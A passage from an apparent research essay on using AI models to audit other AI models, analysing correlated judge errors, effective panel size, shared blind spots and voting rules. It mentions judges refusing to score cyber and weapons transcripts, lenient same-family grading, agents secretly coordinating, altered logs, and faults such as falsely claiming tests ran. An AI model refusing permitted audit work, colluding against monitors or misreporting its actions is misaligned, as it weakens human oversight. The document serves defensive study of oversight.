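Ghanem and Al-Bander justify this weakest-link rule by imagining someone who wants an undeserved good report and can attack any of the three points. A corrupt auditor will sign any report, a related auditor may miss what the target misses, and altered logs can support any conclusion. This argument applies better to deliberate deception than to accidental shared blind spots. An in-house team using an unrelated model and a regulator using the target's sibling could both get an overall 1, though only the regulator has much reason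 to worry about shared training. The protocol therefore requires auditors to publish all three grades.

If either model's lineage is undisclosed, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1, on the principle that "unknown is not independent". This is a sensible default, since developers disclose so little about training. Applied strictly, it would limit nearly every audit of one commercial model by another to a 1. But the protocol calls for a model's alignment data only where the developer has disclosed it, so an auditor could apparently get a 2 for having a different maker and different tools. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3, which gave the same wrong answer to almost every question they both got wrong, might then count as independent.

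### What a second auditor catches

Suppose two auditors each miss a share p of a target's faults. If their misses are unrelated, both miss p × p = p² of the faults. If their misses are related, the correlation between them is

r = (share that both miss − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The top line is the overlap beyond chance. The bottom line is the most that this overlap could be, which happens when the auditors always miss the same faults and the share that both miss is p. Rearranging gives

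share that both miss = p² + r·p(1 − p).

With p = 0.2, one auditor alone misses 20% of faults. Two auditors both miss 4% of faults if r = 0, 10.4% if r = 0.4 and 15.2% if r = 0.7. Out of every 100 faults, the second auditor catches 16, 9.6 or 4.8 of the 20 that the first one misses. In general, the second auditor catches a fraction (1 − p)(1 − r) of the faults that the first one misses.

The most striking number in the protocol comes from the same formula. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that an ordinary internal audit, in which a company's own team uses a second agent from the target's model family, would find and report 5.9% of the faults that it could in principle see. They treat the target as the first reviewer, since it has already overlooked its own fault. They assume that each reviewer misses 10% of faults and that 90% of those misses have a cause common to both, which amounts to a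 correlation of 0.89. They also assume that an internal team reports 60% of what its agent finds. The result is

0.9 × (1 − 0.89) × 0.6 = 0.059.

Nobody has measured the 90% or the 60% for any real audit, as Ghanem and Al-Bander make clear. When they vary those two assumptions moderately, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The 5.9% also applies to only two of their four kinds of fault. In their model, the internal audit cannot find the other two (an operator rewriting the logs and the two agents secretly coordinating) because it relies on logs that someone could have altered.

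### Nine judges worth about two

With more than two judges, a useful summary is the effective number, which says how many fully independent judges a correlated panel is worth. Let v be the variance of each judge's errors and r the correlation between any two judges. The sum of n judges' errors has variance nv + n(n − 1)rv. Dividing by n² gives the variance of their average, (v/n)(1 + (n − 1)r). For m independent judges it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives

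m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The answer key was the majority verdict of 100 people on each of 1,000 pairs. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth

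9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 judges.

The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Nine judges with the same individual error patterns, but whose errors were independent of each other's, would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Asking the judges to reason step by step made matters slightly worse, because their errors became more alike.

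Copies of one model are worth even less. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B bet against one another on which of two answers to a question was true. The copies' errors had a correlation of about 0.70, which makes the ten equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.70) = 1.4 independent forecasters. The market picked the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy, and a market of forty copies did no better than one copy. As n grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so it would stay below about 1.4 however many copies were added, and below about 2.6 for a panel like Kohli's.

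Begin and colleagues also compared four small models from different families and found an average correlation of 0.40 between them, against 0.68 between copies of the same model. Using a different model clearly helps, but it is less clear that it has to come from another family. In Kohli's panel, sibling pairs such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had a correlation only 0.047 higher than pairs from different families, and the three most similar pairs, led by Claude and Gemini, were all from different families. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for online shops, found a larger gap, with correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Some of its within-family pairs may be one model with two prompts, which would widen the gap. The *SynthAVE* panel was worth about 2.6 judges, but unlike Kohli's, it beat every member.

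These measurements can reverse the protocol's advice. Under its assumptions, an outside firm using a sibling of the target would find and report 26% of the faults that the target overlooked, and an in-house team using another family's model would find and report 31%. With Kohli's correlations and everything else unchanged, the outside firm's share is 0.9 × (1 − 0.436) × 0.9 = 46% and the in-house team's is 0.9 × (1 − 0.389) × 0.6 = 33%. Kohli's judges classified sentences, so these figures are no better than the protocol's as forecasts. But whether a developer should pay for an outside organisation or a model from another family depends on correlations that nobody has measured in an audit.

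Newer models look more alike, if anything. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.41 independent judges. Across six frontier models, the average error correlation was 0.42 for pairs from different companies and 0.40 for pairs of Gemini models.

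The errors of frontier models were almost uncorrelated (0.07) with those of small open models such as Llama 3.1 8B. Adding five small models to the six frontier ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, and judges that make many random mistakes always look independent, so even three judges that toss coins have an effective number of 3. On these pairs, the mixed panel of eleven was slightly less accurate (91.5%) than the three frontier models from different companies (93.3%). On a second set, about safety, where the frontier models were much weaker, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

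Auditors from the same company can also differ. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), several OpenAI models read records of failed agents and tried to identify the step where each agent went wrong. Two GPT-6 judges mostly agreed with each other, tended to blame an early step, and often flagged decoys. GPT-5.5 and the older o3 tended to blame a later step or none. A panel from one developer can therefore contain two lineages, though some of the disagreement arose because the older models changed their own answers between readings.

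### Faults that every auditor misses

A panel's effective number describes its average error, but what matters most in a search for faults is how often every member misses. Suppose a share g of faults is invisible to all the auditors, perhaps because they all learned the same habit, and that each auditor independently misses a share q of the rest. Then k auditors all miss

g + (1 − g)q^k

of the faults. The second term shrinks quickly as k grows, but the first stays where it is. If g = 0.1 and q = 0.11, one auditor misses about 20% of faults, two both miss about 11%, and a hundred all miss 10%. Only an auditor that can see some of the invisible faults would lower that floor.

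Ghanem and Al-Bander first calculated the floor from the correlation between pairs of auditors. They read Kohli's result as a correlation of 0.44, assumed that each auditor misses 10% of faults, and got a floor of 4.6%. Taiko Toeda, who reran their calculations, pointed out that the same correlation could arise with no floor if faults range smoothly from easy to hard. The revised paper compares the two cases.

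| Number of auditors | All miss, if some faults are invisible to everyone | All miss, if faults range from easy to hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00% | 10.00% |
| 2 | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | 4.64% | 0.94% |

In the first case, a developer should stop at two auditors and look for a different kind of check, but in the second, a ninth auditor is still useful. The two cases look the same with one or two auditors, so researchers need at least three, and a set of known faults, to tell them apart. Kohli's data offer rough evidence about judges. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, whereas unrelated errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. The people who made the answer key may have disagreed with each other on some of those 51.

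Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the programs decides each output. The method relies on the programs failing independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* tested this assumption with 27 programs that different people had written from one specification. According to the engineer Jack Ganssle, each program went through a million tests, and many failed on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level, though only for the problem they had set.

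Those programmers shared no code. Later theorists explained the result by the difficulty of the inputs, since people who work separately go wrong on the same hard cases. Unrelated models would tend to do the same, so some of the overlap in what a cross-family panel misses would remain even if developers could prove that their models had nothing in common. Extra programs or auditors can still help, but multiplying their miss rates together doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often they will all miss the same fault.

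The alternative is to test the panel itself, which requires many known faults. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that experiments could never justify the independence assumption for software that must almost never fail. An audit panel has a more modest target, but showing with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1% of faults would still require about 300 independent known faults, and the panel would have to find every one. AuditBench, the set of Llama models with planted faults, has only 14 behaviours.

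### Judges that refuse

These calculations assume that every model on the panel does its job, but in 2026 several didn't. Slater and colleagues, who ran the audits in which Grok seemed to treat Grok leniently, first used Claude Sonnet 5 as their only judge. It refused to score so many transcripts that they replaced it with the average score from three open models from other families, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K3. The three agreed moderately well on the target's behaviour, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

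The researchers also had to leave one auditor, GPT-5.6 Sol, out of their analysis of whether a target would follow harmful instructions. OpenAI's system flagged the auditor's work in those tests as a possible cybersecurity risk and blocked it, unless the researchers had given the auditor a real codebase to work from. An auditor from another family may therefore be unable to test for a fault even if it has no blind spot for that fault.

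Refusals are most common on the subjects where an audit matters most. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to make Petri audits look more like ordinary use. They had Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol rate how the auditor had behaved in 893 transcripts. Opus 5 declined to rate 126 of them (14%), mostly ones about cyberattacks or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. GPT-5.6 Sol declined 9 (1%). When one judge declined, the researchers used only the other's rating.

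Averaging only the scores of the judges that answer is a reasonable way to handle missing data, but it reduces a panel of two families to one for the most dangerous subjects. It can also shift the scores. Suppose Opus would give a transcript a 9 for misconduct and GPT gives it a 5. The average is 7 if both judges answer and 5 if Opus refuses. Ahlqvist and colleagues handled refusals more carefully in their main scores. If a judge refused a scenario under one auditing method, they dropped that judge's scores for it under every method, so that each comparison covered the same scenarios.

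A judge's family doesn't reliably predict whether it will refuse. In *JudgeSense* (2026), three Claude models judged the relevance of medical documents using identical prompts. Sonnet refused 24.7% of the time, Opus 5.1% and Haiku never. Anyone planning a panel should first try each judge on a sample of the worst transcripts, and publish the number of refusals with the scores.

Open models like the three that Slater and colleagues used partly solve the problems of refusal and confidentiality that come with a competitor's closed model. A developer can fine-tune them to accept auditing work and run them on its own computers. But they may be weaker auditors than the best closed models, and one trained on the target's output could have picked up some of the target's habits.

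### Averages and single alarms

Petri's published results average the scores that several judges give a transcript. Averaging suits a comparison between models, but it can hide a fault that only one judge detected. If a lie deserves an 8, and one judge gives it 8 while two give it 1, the average is 3.3, and probably nobody will read the transcript.

The opposite rule is to read every transcript that any judge flags. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of real faults and wrongly flag 2% of harmless transcripts, and the correlation between their errors is 0.4 for both kinds. The formula for joint misses then gives these results.

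| What a person reads | Faults found | False alarms in 2,000 harmless transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Whatever one judge flags | 80% | 40 |
| Whatever either judge flags | 90% | 64 |
| Only what both judges flag | 70% | 16 |

Following up an alarm from either judge finds ten points more faults than using one judge, but people have to read 24 more transcripts. That seems a reasonable amount of extra work for a release audit. Each added judge means more reading, especially if one is careless, because a person has to read every false alarm. However, a weak judge does less harm under this rule than when scores are averaged, because it can waste people's time but can't lower a better judge's score.

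Requiring both judges to agree is the wrong rule for a search, but it makes a claim harder to dismiss. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studied how often chatbots leave out important information when their memory includes a user's preference for short answers. It counted an item as missing only if a GPT judge and a Qwen judge both marked it missing. The GPT judge was stricter, especially with a model from its own family, so using it alone would have made the count much higher.

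More elaborate voting rules have helped little so far. The established methods that Kohli tried, including one that weighted judges by their known accuracy, closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Hossain and colleagues tested a rule that counts only the votes from outside a group of judges known to share a weakness. In an audit of a Claude model, three Claude judges who reported no problem couldn't then outvote one GPT judge who reported a specific one. The rule is attractive where people know which judges share a fault, but a plain majority came out best every time when the researchers used a small set of trusted answers to choose among voting rules for eight datasets of factual claims.

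Whatever the rule, extra judges add less certainty than the number of scores implies. Hossain and colleagues took samples of 100 answer pairs with ten votes on each. When they treated the votes as 1,000 separate observations, 79% of the samples showed a significant difference between good and bad answers, compared with 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. The number of scores in the Petri pilot also overstates certainty, because all five judges scored the same transcripts.

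### Other families and other kinds of check

A fixed check, such as a script that compares a model's claims with its tool records, has no training in common with the target, so it should beat any panel at catching faults like claiming to have run a test that never ran. A fixed standard can also make a judge's family matter less. When Claude Opus 4.8 marked puzzle answers in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) with only fragments of the solution, it was 1.4 points more generous to Claude models than the other judges were. With a full reference answer, that gap fell to 0.3 points.

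Fixed checks cover only what their authors thought of. Ghanem and Al-Bander give the best grade for shared components to a check that anyone can reproduce, but warn that it gives no information about anything it doesn't test. A script can confirm that an auditor described the same load-bearing wall to the target with and without the engineer's credentials, but it can't easily detect whether the target's second reply was more flattering than its first.

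People's errors overlap less than models' errors do. Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones on the sentence tasks. That estimate is probably too high, because it draws labels at random from the same people whose majority verdict is the answer key. People may also be poor judges of flattery, because models partly learned to flatter from human approval. Human labels are still the only way to find out whether a panel has improved or only become more uniform. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clearer rubrics made five judges agree more with one another but no more with people. Even a small number of labels can help. Ahlqvist and colleagues labelled 65 transcripts by hand and found that a judge matched people better when it scored one quality at a time than when it scored them all at once, as Petri does by default.

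Inspecting a model's internal activity, as Anthropic already does in its release audits, can reveal faults that no judge could find by reading the model's output. But developers rarely give outsiders the access this requires, and some of the tools rely on a copy of the target model, so inspection is more a complement to an auditor from a second model family than a substitute for one.

All three of these alternatives examine existing conversations. If a related auditor never varies the user's credentials, a script, a human reader and a probe of the model's internals will all miss the flattery of experts, because it never occurs in those conversations. An auditor from another family might create the missing situation, as might a person who writes a new seed, and a small share of the budget could be enough. Suppose the related auditor never brings out a fault that an outside auditor brings out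 in 1% of its conversations. In an audit of 2,000 conversations, giving the outside auditor 100 of them would give a 63% chance of bringing out the fault at least once, and giving it 300 would raise that to 95%. The developer could keep its strongest auditor for the rest.
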